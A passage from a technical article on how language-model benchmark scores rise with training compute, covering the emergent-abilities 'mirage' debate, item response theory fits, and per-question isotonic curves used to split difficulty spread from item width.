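Longer answers therefore have somewhat steeper curves, but the effect soon levels off, and the rise never takes less than 3.08s. The threshold, however, keeps moving up as answers get longer. With a scale of half a decade, a hundred-token answer needs about 300 times as much compute as a one-token answer to reach 50%.

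Mixed answer lengths thus create difficulty spread. If a third of a benchmark's answers have one token, a third have ten and a third have a hundred, and every token is equally hard, then all of the difficulty spread comes from answer length. The curves are asymmetric, so the variance split must use their mean positions, which are 0, 2.83s and 5.18s above b. The variance of these means is 4.48s² and the average item variance is 2.23s², so difficulty spread accounts for 67% of the total variance.

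Real answers depart from this model. If errors tend to occur together, length raises the threshold by less, and if one token is much harder than the rest, it largely determines the curve. A language model that reasons at length can also correct its mistakes, so not every token has to be right.

### The mirage debate

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that appear suddenly in large language models. In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric can make abilities seem to appear this way. They found that more than 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

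"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size, but scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed smooth improvement. With more test problems, even the smallest models had a small but real success rate on exact match, which the original tests had too few problems to detect.

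Their mathematical model assumes that the loss on each token, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token, falls as a power of the number of parameters N. If L tokens must all be right, accuracy is

exp(−L(N/c)^α),

where c is a constant and α is negative. Multiplying by L has the same effect as increasing c, so on a logarithmic axis a longer answer moves the curve to the right by log₁₀(L)/|α| decades without changing its shape. If α is −0.5, a ten-token answer has a threshold two decades above that of a one-token answer, and both curves take 2.7 decades of model size to rise from 10% to 90%. In this model, then, all-or-nothing scoring of longer answers adds to difficulty spread and leaves item width alone. The rise looks more sudden because the plot now includes the long flat stretch before it.

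Critics accepted much of the arithmetic but disputed its importance. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, argued that people want an exact match on many tasks, such as 15 + 23, where the answer should be 38 and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei also knew of no substantial evidence that smooth scores could predict exact-match results. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) adds that real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, often require every one of several steps to succeed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that researchers may identify the right smooth score only after seeing the jump.

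Later experiments also found jumps under continuous scores. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at the guessing rate until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability of the right answer, a continuous score, had the same turning point.

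A third measure, the Brier score, had been improving before that point. It is the squared error of the probabilities a model assigns to the options, so lower is better. The early improvement came from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers. Until their loss reached the turning point, they did no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options 25%. A researcher who counted this early improvement as part of the rise would overestimate the item width.

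Smooth scores for multiple-choice questions have another weakness, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the right answer on a question with four options. It chooses correctly if the three wrong options share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrongly if one of them gets all of it. Whether an item counts as solved therefore depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options, as well as on how much it gives the right one.

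Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely each question's score followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to add up to one across the available options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and top-choice accuracy followed compute less closely still. Changes in the probabilities of wrong options do not cancel out when scores are averaged over questions. So even if the probability of the right answer grows smoothly, the question's curve may not be smooth under the score that the benchmark reports.

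The probability of the right option can fall as compute grows. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its questions into ten groups by difficulty. As compute grew, performance on hard questions worsened and then improved, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. One hard question asks in which direction heat does not flow. On average, the smaller models gave the right answer a probability of 18% and the answer that ignores the word "not" 29%. Wu and Lo sorted the questions by the scores of these same smaller models, which will have put many questions with an early dip into the hardest group. The pattern may therefore be less pronounced in questions chosen another way, but an item with such a dip still violates the assumption that item curves never fall.

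By late 2026 the debate had moved to a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps, since researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous scores and in models' internal representations.

A practical reason to keep the benchmark's own score is that the two variances in the split add up to the variance of the aggregate curve only if the item curves average to that curve. If the width is measured in probability and the threshold in exact match, they belong to different curves, and the sum of their variances is meaningless.

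Pass-or-fail scoring can measure small success rates if a model attempts each question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers until one or two were correct, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts per question, and estimated the success rate as the number of correct answers divided by the number of attempts. They could detect success rates of about one in 100,000, where a conventional test would show zero. Using results from smaller models, they predicted a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a programming benchmark to within 0.05%. The method does not suit multiple-choice questions, because guessing alone produces a much higher success rate than the ones it is designed to detect.

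### The horizontal axis

Rescaling the axis linearly doesn't change the spread share, because stretching the axis by a factor k multiplies every variance by k², which cancels in the ratio. The share is therefore the same whether compute is measured in natural or base-ten logarithms. It is also the same on an axis of estimated ability, if estimated ability rises linearly with log compute.

Model size can also serve as the horizontal axis. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Hu and colleagues trained their models on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and when that ratio is constant, compute grows as the square of model size. All widths are then twice as large in decades of compute as in decades of parameters, and the spread share is the same. If the ratio varies between models, as it often does between developers, no single factor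 converts one axis into the other.

A non-linear change of axis preserves the share only in special cases. If every item jumps vertically, the share is 100% on any axis, and if all items have identical curves, it is zero on any axis. Between these extremes, it can change a great deal. For example, if a benchmark has normal-ogive items (cumulative normal curves) one decade wide and normally distributed thresholds with a standard deviation of one decade, its spread share is 50% on an axis of log compute but 0.5% on an axis of compute itself. The share falls because squared distances at the high-compute end dominate the total, and each item's own curve has a very long tail there.

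Wei defends the logarithmic axis by arguing that developers scale models by multiples. Google's PaLM models, for instance, grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. A logarithmic axis also suits the split, which is meant to find out how many further multiplications of compute a gain will take.

In the experiments of Du and colleagues, models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of the same text, had nearly the same test results when their pre-training loss was the same. Item curves plotted against loss rather than compute would therefore have less scatter from differences in how developers divide compute between model size and data. But losses are not directly comparable between models that were trained on different text or that split text into tokens differently.

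Loss is also a non-linear function of log compute. With the amount of training text fixed, it follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a,

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in model size removes, and N₀ and a are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in size shrinks the removable part by the same factor, so later decades take up less room on the loss axis. If each decade of compute halves the removable part, the benchmark with a 50% share on log compute has a share of 38% on the loss axis. Plotting the logarithm of L − L∞ instead makes the relation linear and restores the 50%, but the result then depends on a good estimate of L∞.

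### A recommended default

A sensible default is to sample repeated answers to one fixed wording of the question, apply the benchmark's own score, and plot the success rate against the base-ten logarithm of training compute. This describes the models people use and the score they read. The models should come from one family with a consistent training recipe, because a curve drawn through models from many developers also reflects differences between the developers' methods.

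Researchers who report a spread share obtained this way should also report the prompt, the sampling temperature, the number of answers per question, the scoring rule with its guessing rate, and the range of answer lengths. They should explain how they estimated compute, whether the ratio of training tokens to parameters was constant, and how many training runs they used for each point. If they used only one run per point, they should say that item width and difficulty spread may both include random variation from the seed. If they have several runs, they should report the variance within runs and between runs separately, so that a forecaster can include both and someone assessing a finished model can leave out the between-run variance.

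## Fitting question difficulties against training compute

Fitting a separate curve to each question requires many models of known compute, and even then the data will cover only part of the rise for most questions. Item response theory (IRT) eases this problem by pooling results. It assigns each model an ability, and each question a difficulty and a discrimination (how steeply success rises with ability). Describing M models on N questions then takes about M + 2N numbers instead of M × N separate success rates. If ability rises linearly with log compute, these numbers convert directly into thresholds, item widths and a spread share.

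### From a table of results to a spread share

Fitting starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per question. A cell can hold a success rate over repeated attempts, a probability, or a single 1 or 0, and this choice determines what the fitted discrimination means. Discrimination describes how gradually models become reliable on a question if the cells hold success rates, but it describes how much models of similar ability agree on the question if each model gives one deterministic answer.

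The next step is to fit the two-parameter model

P = σ(d(θ − z)),

where θ is ability, z difficulty and d discrimination. The fitting program searches for the values that make the observed table most probable. Multiple-choice questions need a floor g for guessing, which changes the formula to g + (1 − g)σ(d(θ − z)). Stanford AIMS Lab includes this version in its software library as the three-parameter model. Each question then counts in the split in proportion to the height of its rise, 1 − g.

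The researcher then plots the abilities against x, the base-ten logarithm of training compute, and fits a straight line, θ = ax + c. Substituting the line into the two-parameter model gives

P = σ(d(ax + c − z)) = σ(ad(x − (z − c)/a)).

This is a logistic item curve on the compute axis, with its threshold at (z − c)/a and a scale of 1/(ad) decades. If the regression used natural logarithms, multiplying its slope by 2.303 gives ability per decade.

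Suppose that ability rises by 1.5 with each tenfold increase in training compute and equals zero at 10²⁴ FLOP, so that a = 1.5 and c = −36. Three imaginary questions would convert as follows.

| Difficulty z | Discrimination d | Threshold | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1 | 10²³ FLOP | 2.9 decades |
| 0 | 2 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5 decades |
| 3 | 3 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.0 decade |

The last step is the split itself. The variance of the thresholds is Var(z)/a², and the average variance of the item curves is the mean of π²/(3a²d²). Both contain a², which cancels from the ratio:

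spread share = Var(z) / (Var(z) + mean of π²/(3d²)).

For the three questions, Var(z) is 3.5 and the mean of π²/(3d²) is 1.49, so the spread share is 70%. The share also doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of the ability scale, because doubling all abilities and difficulties halves all discriminations. This holds only if the difficulties and discriminations come from the same fit and nobody has rescaled one without the other.

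The slope cancels only if the line is straight. If ability levels off at high compute, a single slope does not describe all questions, so the researcher has to convert each question's curve separately.

Models also scatter around the line, because two developers can train models of different ability with the same compute. The formula above applies to models exactly on the line. A forecast for a model that nobody has trained yet should also include the variance of the scatter, in squared units of ability, in the denominator. A variance of 1 would lower the share in the example from 70% to 58%.

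### Ten benchmarks and 6,612 checkpoints

*Item Response Scaling Laws* carries out the procedure as far as the regression. Its models come from DataDecide, a suite of language models trained on 25 different mixtures of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Each training run has 6 to 30 saved checkpoints, for a total of 6,612. The researchers used the checkpoints' results on 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks, so the full table has about 249 million cells.

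Most earlier applications of IRT to language models used right-or-wrong answers. Here each cell of the table holds the probability the checkpoint assigns to the text of the right answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The researchers therefore replaced the usual loss for binary answers with a Beta loss, which treats each observed probability as a draw from a Beta distribution, a distribution over values from 0 to 1. The mean of that distribution, P, is the value the IRT model predicts. A precision parameter φ sets how closely the observations should cluster around the mean, with a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)/(φ + 1)).

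AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.beta_twopl* (2026) sets φ to 10 by default, which gives a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around a prediction of 50%. The code accepts only values strictly between 0 and 1. Results from repeated attempts often include exact zeros and ones, so a binomial likelihood, which models the number of successes, suits them better.

A probability carries more information than a right-or-wrong answer. In simulations with 100 questions and equal discriminations, the Beta loss recovered the difficulties almost perfectly from two models, while the binary loss needed at least 64 for similar accuracy. When discriminations varied, the binary loss approached the Beta loss's accuracy only with 128 models. These simulations favor the method because the simulated probabilities followed the IRT formula apart from random errors of about one percentage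 point, and real questions can depart from a logistic curve by much more.

With the real data, estimated ability rose linearly with log compute on all ten benchmarks. The researchers fitted this line only to the final checkpoint of each model size. The learning rate (the size of each training update) follows a schedule during a run, so a model's ability at an intermediate checkpoint is a poor guide to what a model fully trained with the same compute would achieve.

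An earlier version of *Item Response Scaling Laws* followed larger models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, through training checkpoints. Ability estimated from right-or-wrong answers showed the same abrupt changes as accuracy, while ability estimated from probabilities rose smoothly. The final version reports a linear trend for right-or-wrong answers too, but it used the DataDecide models. Anyone who applies the method to other models or scores therefore has to check again that the trend is linear.

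The researchers also tested whether abilities carry over from easy questions to hard ones. They split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half, estimated each checkpoint's ability from the easy half alone, and used it to predict the average curve of the hard half. The predictions were close. Abilities estimated from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted the curve on the harder ARC Challenge, and abilities estimated separately on the two benchmarks correlated at 0.99.

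This supports using a single ability axis for questions of very different difficulty, which the split requires. But the difficulties of the hard questions came from other models' answers to those same questions. The test therefore shows that the method can predict how new models will do on known questions, but not that it can estimate the difficulty of a question on which no model has begun to improve.

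Difficulties can also change with the way researchers run the test. The earlier version compared difficulties from a public leaderboard, where models gave their single preferred answer, with difficulties from repeated random sampling. The two sets agreed closely on only three of the six benchmarks. A table that combines results from several evaluation setups may therefore contain differences in difficulty that no single setup would produce.

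### Where the fits failed

The main practical test used results from smaller models to predict which of two text mixtures would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. The 20 mixtures held back for testing form 190 pairs. On ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and MMLU, the Beta fits did about as well as a conventional curve fitted to each benchmark's average probability. On CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA and SocialIQA, they did better than all the alternatives. On BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), the fits showed no predictive trend.

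*Item Response Scaling Laws* attributes these failures to questions that are too similar. The fitted difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. The discriminations also vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.14 on BoolQ and 0.30 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.61 on ARC Challenge.

A benchmark can be informative even if its questions are all about equally hard. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information one question gives about a model's ability with the standard formula for Fisher information, d²P(1 − P), where d is the steepness of the question's curve and P is the model's probability of answering correctly. This is highest, at d²/4, when ability equals difficulty, so a hundred equally hard questions with steep curves would measure models near that difficulty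 very precisely. On BoolQ and HellaSwag, information is low at all the abilities plotted, which suggests that the questions' curves are shallow as well as close together.

### The spread shares these fits imply

The spread shares in this table come from applying the formula above to the difficulties published in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, which does not calculate the shares itself. The formula also requires discriminations, and the calculation assumes that these are the same for all questions in a benchmark.

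| Benchmark | Standard deviation of difficulty | Share if d = 1 | Share if d = 2 | d needed for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.55 | 8% | 27% | 3.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 2.5% | 9% | 6.3 |
| BoolQ | 0.19 | 1% | 4% | 9.5 |

The paper reports the standard deviations of the discriminations but shows their typical size only in histograms, so the right column of the table remains uncertain. Variation in the discriminations lowers the shares, because the average of 1/d² is larger than 1 divided by the square of the average d. If the discriminations on ARC Challenge are lognormally distributed with an average of 1 and the reported standard deviation of 0.61, the share is 3% instead of 8%. The values in the table are therefore upper limits for a given average discrimination.

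If BoolQ's questions had a discrimination of 9.5, each one's information would peak at about 23, and the benchmark's information curve would have a tall peak less than one unit of ability wide. The reported curve is low and flat, so the spread share on BoolQ is probably a few per cent at most. The curve for ARC Challenge has a pronounced peak, which suggests steeper item curves, but its spread share could still be anywhere from a few per cent to well above a quarter.

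Low shares here would mean that the probability assigned to the right answer grows slowly on each question, not that accuracy does. Suppose the length adjustment uses a common method, the geometric mean per character. If the probability of a 20-character answer rises a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%, the adjusted value rises only from 63% to 79%. Over the same interval, the right answer may overtake all the wrong ones, so that accuracy on the question jumps from 0 to 1. The adjusted probability therefore has a much wider item curve than accuracy, the score most people read.

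The adjusted probability also has a floor above zero, which the two-parameter model does not include. A language model that picks uniformly among 50,000 tokens of five characters each would give every character sequence an adjusted probability of about 11%. The lower half of an item's fitted rise may therefore include a range in which no model can score.

The small size of the models adds to the uncertainty. If training text grows in proportion to model size, the range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters covers about 4.8 orders of magnitude of compute. All of it lies far below the compute of current leading models, so the data include at most the start of the rise on the hardest questions. On BoolQ, the models may have learned so little that there is hardly any rise in scores to break down.

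### Difficulties for 25 current benchmarks

Sun and colleagues fitted question difficulties for newer benchmarks, using results from far stronger models. Their 25 benchmarks cover mathematics, coding, science, logic, medicine, instruction following and agentic tasks, which require a series of actions. For most of them, they tested 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. Each model attempted every question 32 times on small mathematics competitions such as AIME, 8 times on larger mathematics sets and 4 times on most other benchmarks. For the four agentic benchmarks, they took results for 15 to 66 models from a public leaderboard, with one attempt per task.

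They used the one-parameter (Rasch) model, which fixes every discrimination at 1, and added a guessing term for multiple-choice questions. The spread share then simplifies to

Var(z) / (Var(z) + 3.29).

This calculation needs no compute figures because the slope a cancels, but it assumes that ability rises linearly with log compute. That is a strong assumption for 12 models from many developers. Without it, the share describes the ability scale rather than compute.

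However, Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark's difficulties so that the easiest question is at 0 and the hardest is at 1. This suits their study of gaps, but it removes the unit that the split depends on. Suppose a benchmark's difficulties are spread evenly over their range. Difficulty accounts for 9% of the variance if the original range was 2 units of ability and 72% if it was 10 units, but the rescaled difficulties are identical. Difficulty accounts for half the variance when the original range is 6.3 units.

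Their robustness checks do not fill this gap. When they left out one model at a time and refitted the data, the new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones on every benchmark tested. But doubling the distances between all the difficulties could greatly change the spread share even though it would leave the correlation the same.

The fit also depends on the prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. Sun and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which combines this prior with the data. Their prior for difficulty is normal with a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to a spread share of 23%. When a table holds little information about a question, the estimate stays close to the prior. They also tried learning the standard deviation from the data and report highly consistent difficulties.

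### Gaps between difficulties

The rescaled difficulties show how evenly each benchmark covers its own range. On 8 of the 25 benchmarks, the largest gap in difficulty between neighbouring questions takes up at least 10% of the range. The largest of all is 22%, on the mathematics competition AMC23, which has 40 questions. The five largest gaps on AIME 2024 together cover half the range. Small benchmarks naturally have larger gaps, but HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, has one of 16.5%. Across benchmarks, the largest gap is typically 3.9 times as wide as one would expect if the same number of questions were placed at random.

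Sun and colleagues prove that researchers can miss an improvement, however often they repeat the test, if the improvement occurs only within a range of difficulty narrower than the largest gap in difficulty between one question and the next. The proof assumes that a model can improve at one level of difficulty and nowhere else.

How often this happens depends on item width, the range of ability over which the chance of success on a question rises. In the one-parameter model, that chance rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of ability. Higher ability improves the chance of success on every question, most of all on those near the model's level, so a model whose ability is in a gap keeps improving on the questions on either side. Even if all questions were in two equal clusters at the edges of the gap, the score's rise would slow in the middle only if the clusters were more than 2.6 units apart.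 The AMC23 gap would be that wide only if the difficulties covered about 12 units in total. If item curves are much steeper than the one-parameter model assumes, far smaller gaps will produce a plateau.

To fill the gaps, the researchers had a language model rewrite existing questions until their estimated difficulty fell near the middle of a gap. Adding three of these questions to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. In a separate experiment on eight mathematics benchmarks, the researchers removed questions until the difficulties were spread more evenly. The average rank correlation between a benchmark's ordering of the models and the ordering from the other seven benchmarks rose from 0.89 to 0.93. Adding or removing questions can change the difficulty spread, so a spread share is valid only for the version of the benchmark it was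 calculated from.

### One discrimination or many

The one-parameter model is more stable than the two-parameter model. Sun and colleagues compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. BIC favoured the one-parameter model on 21 of the 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the two-parameter fits had numerical problems. On questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the two-parameter fit had 983 divergent transitions, a sign that the fitting program had not explored the possible values properly, while the one-parameter fit had none.

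On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, BIC favours the one-parameter model by 545 points, but this is hardly evidence that all the questions' curves are equally steep. BIC's penalty for each extra parameter is the logarithm of the number of observations. If the 12 × 500 cells of the table are the observations, the penalty for 500 discriminations is about 4,350 points. The two-parameter model must then have improved the fit by about 3,800 points, or 7.6 per question. If the discriminations were equal, chance would produce an improvement of roughly 1 per question. Excess variation between repeated attempts could explain part of the difference.

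If the curves differ, the one-parameter model tends to overstate the spread share. Suppose the variance of difficulty is 3.29, and half of a benchmark's questions have a discrimination of 0.5 and the other half 2. The correct spread share is 32%, but a researcher who gave every question an intermediate discrimination of 1 would report 50%.

The two-parameter model can err in the other direction, since very shallow curves dominate the average of 1/d². If 99 questions have a discrimination of 1 and one has a discrimination of 0.1, that one question doubles the item-width term. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks and found that many questions with low discrimination had wrong answer keys. Stronger models may even do worse on a mislabelled question, which gives a falling curve. Stanford AIMS Lab's library, like many others,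 allows only positive discriminations, so it can only fit a falling curve as an almost flat one with a very large width.

Discrimination is also hard to estimate for a question that few models solve. Suppose that success on a question is 5% at an ability of 0 and 10% at an ability of 1. The two-parameter curve through these points has a difficulty of 3.9 and a discrimination of 0.75. If the second success rate were 8% instead, the difficulty would be 5.9 and the discrimination 0.50, and the variance of the item curve would more than double. An error of two percentage points changes both terms of the split. The one-parameter model avoids this by taking its slope from the other questions, which helps only if the hard question has a similar slope.

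A compromise is to let discriminations vary but draw them towards a common value estimated from all the questions, as Hofmann and colleagues do with hierarchical priors. The less data a question has, the closer its discrimination is drawn to the average. A researcher can then calculate the spread share for each sampled set of parameter values, which gives a range instead of a single number. If the one-parameter share lies far outside that range, the next step is to check the answer keys of the questions with the lowest discriminations.

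## Tracing single questions without assuming a curve shape

Item response theory (IRT) needs little data per question because it assumes that every question has a logistic curve. With more data, a researcher can drop that assumption and instead test each question many times on several models, order the models from weakest to strongest, and fit a curve that may rise or stay level but never fall. This kind of fit, called isotonic regression, can follow a sudden jump, a steady climb or a staircase equally well.

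### Six models and twenty attempts

Suppose six models each attempt a question 20 times, with success rates of 0%, 0%, 30%, 20%, 75% and 100%. The only fall is from the third model to the fourth. The usual fitting method, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, replaces neighbouring values that are out of order with their average, so it gives both of these models 25% and leaves the others unchanged. If the average had been lower than the value before it, the algorithm would have included that value and averaged again.

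BSDProbe, the method in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, calculates its boundary position and boundary width from such a line. It places the weakest model at 0 and the strongest at 1, spaces the others evenly between them, and joins the fitted values with straight segments. The position is the point where the line is halfway up, which in the example is 0.7, midway between the fourth and fifth models. The width is the distance between the points where the line has completed a quarter and three quarters of its rise. In the example, these points are the third model, at 0.4, and the fifth, at 0.8, so the width is 0.4.

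| Successes out of 20, weakest to strongest model | Position | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 20, 20, 20 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 6, 4, 15, 20 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The first row shows the smallest width that can be measured with six models. The width is 0.1 whether the score on the question jumped at a precise amount of compute or rose steadily over the whole gap between two models. Very gradual rises are also hard to tell apart. A rise over four orders of magnitude of compute and a rise over ten both look almost straight over a short range of models, so both have a width of about 0.5.

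The width of a single question can also be unstable. If the third model in the last row had succeeded five times instead of six, the pooled value would be 22.5%. The line would then complete a quarter of its rise only after the fourth model, and the width would drop from 0.40 to 0.19. Because one answer out of 120 can change a width this much, these widths are more useful as averages over many questions.

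### Six benchmarks

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* applies the method to six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K and MATH (school and competition mathematics), and PopQA and TriviaQA (short factual questions). The main models are the Qwen3 family, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison models are six Qwen2.5 models and a mixed set from the Llama, GLM and DeepSeek families. Each model answered every question 20 times.

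GPQA has the largest average width in all three sets of models, so success on its questions rises the most gradually along the line of models. On Qwen3, GSM8K and MATH questions have earlier positions on average than GPQA and PopQA questions.

For comparison, one can read a position and a width from the average scores of the Qwen3 models in the same way. The table shows the results for the accuracies published in the paper. The calculation keeps the models in order of size and pools two tiny reversals on MATH. The fourth column shows the results when each model is placed at the logarithm of its parameter count.

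| Benchmark | Position of the average score | Width of the average score | Same width in decades of model size | Questions with a suspicious fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 8% |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 9% |
| MMLU | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 32% |
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 25% |
| PopQA | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 20% |
| GPQA | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 56% |

GPQA's average score also has the greatest width on the evenly spaced scale, about 50% more than MMLU's, but the two widths are nearly equal in decades of model size. MMLU scores rise mostly among the smallest models, which are far apart in size, such as those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which are 0.45 decades apart. Much of GPQA's rise comes among larger models that are closer together, such as those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which are 0.24 decades apart. The evenly spaced scale distorts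 the widths of single questions in the same way, so part of GPQA's extra item width may only reflect which model sizes Qwen released.

A width on a scale of six ranks therefore has no fixed equivalent in decades of compute. The researchers also rank the models by accuracy on each benchmark, and this order does not always match model size. On MATH, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ranks above the 8-billion one and the 14-billion model above the 32-billion one, so a higher-ranked model can have used less compute. The models in the mixed set come from developers with different training methods. Even within one family, converting model size to compute requires knowing how much text each model trained on.

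### From a fitted line to a spread share

An isotonic fit can still provide the mean position and variance that the variance equation needs for each question, if each model is placed at its own log compute. The fitted line shows what share of a question's rise happens between each pair of neighbouring models. If each share is spread evenly over its gap, the rise between x₁ and x₂ has its mean at the midpoint and a variance of (x₂ − x₁)²/12. Combining the gaps gives the mean and variance for the whole question.

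If the six models are the Qwen3 models in order of size, the question with 0, 0, 6, 4, 15 and 20 successes has a quarter of its rise between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, half between 8 and 14 billion, and a quarter between 14 and 32 billion. The mean position of the rise is about 9 billion parameters, and the item width is 0.34 decades of model size. A question whose whole rise fell between two neighbouring models would have an item width of 0.07 to 0.13 decades, depending on the gap between their sizes. After doing this for every question, a researcher can calculate the spread share, weighting each question by the height of its rise.

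This split covers only the part of each rise within the models' size range, which for Qwen3 spans 1.7 decades. The restriction matters most for questions whose fitted line does not rise. These make up 61.93% of PopQA questions for Qwen3, so the positions and widths describe fewer than two in five. Even the largest of the six models scores only 28% on PopQA, so no model can yet answer most of the flat questions, probably, and leaving them out understates the spread in difficulty.

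A flat line can also hide large changes. On one MMLU question about the name of a logical fallacy, the six Qwen3 models succeeded 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1 times out of 20. Pooling the results of neighbouring models until the success rate no longer fell from one model to the next gave a flat line at 50%. Two of the four options were different names for the same fallacy, but only one of them counted as correct.

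*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* tests for such cases separately. The test measures how much worse the never-falling line fits the counts than the raw success rates do, then compares that gap with the gaps in simulations where success never falls. It flags a question if a gap at least that large occurs in at most 5% of simulations. The share of flagged questions ranges from 3.79% for GSM8K on Qwen2.5 to 57.59% for GPQA on the mixed set. Chance alone could flag up to about 5% of questions, so it could explain the lowest rates but not those for GPQA, which are at least 48% in all three sets.

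Some of the falls on GPQA may come from weak models guessing. The smallest Qwen3 model scores 29% there, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. If a guessing model tends to pick the same option each time for a given question, it will get some questions right on nearly every attempt by luck. A somewhat stronger model that gets those questions wrong through mistaken reasoning will then appear to have lost an ability.

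The researchers also checked how much the results depend on the amount of data. Using only 5 of the 20 answers changed a question's width by an average of 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the benchmark. Removing one of the four middle models changed it by 0.04 to 0.08. On four of the six benchmarks, removing one model changed the width more than removing three quarters of the answers. A researcher with a limited budget should therefore usually add models before collecting more answers, if the same family has more models.

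### One answer per model

An earlier paper with the same first author, *STEM* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), describes a method that uses much less data. The team ran eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on six benchmarks and recorded one result per model and question. If the smaller models all fail a question and the larger ones all solve it, the question gets a "transition index", which is the position of the smallest model that solves it when the eight are ranked from smallest to largest. A question that all eight solve has an index of 1, and one that none of them solve has an index of 9.

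The index assumes that models fail a question below a single threshold and solve it above, as in the staggered benchmark. The share of questions that did not fit this pattern was 13.16% on GSM8K, 37.72% on MMLU, 41.94% on MATH and 65.85% on GPQA. When a small model solves a question that a larger one fails, Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the small model had probably memorised the answer during training.

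Gradual item curves would produce the same violations without any memorisation. Suppose that the chance of success on a question rises in equal steps across eight models, from one in nine for the smallest to eight in nine for the largest. If each model answers once, a sound question has a 76% chance of breaking the pattern of a single switch from wrong to right. If all eight models instead guess independently among four options, that chance is 85%. The violation rates therefore combine item width, guessing, format errors and contamination, and separating these causes requires repeated answers.

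*STEM* also sorts questions into simple, intermediate and difficult ones, which make up 26.77%, 20.70% and 52.53% of GPQA. The simple share exactly equals the smallest model's official score, and the difficult share exactly equals 100% minus the largest model's. The intermediate share is therefore the difference between two average scores, and the lockstep benchmark, on which all questions improve together, could produce the same three numbers.

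In each of 100 trials, the method correctly placed Llama 3 8B between the two smallest Qwen3 models and GLM-4 9B between the second and third smallest. But if questions had sharp thresholds in the same order for every model family, Llama's accuracy should have fallen from nearly 100% to nearly zero between one index and the next. It fell by 34 points, and GLM's largest drop was about 20 points. The order of difficulty seems to carry over only partly to other families.

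### Profiles of single images

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) had already traced individual test items in image classification. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, they trained each type of classifier 10 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 50 times on the smaller CIFAR-10. They followed every test image through training and plotted the share of runs that labelled it correctly against the classifier's average accuracy on all test images. They call this curve the image's accuracy profile.

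With average accuracy on the horizontal axis, the mean of all profiles is always a diagonal line, because at an average accuracy of 60% the images have an average success rate of 60%. As with the staggered and lockstep benchmarks, this mean does not reveal the split. The spread share is zero if every profile follows the diagonal, and 100% if every profile jumps from 0 to 1 at points spread evenly over the axis.

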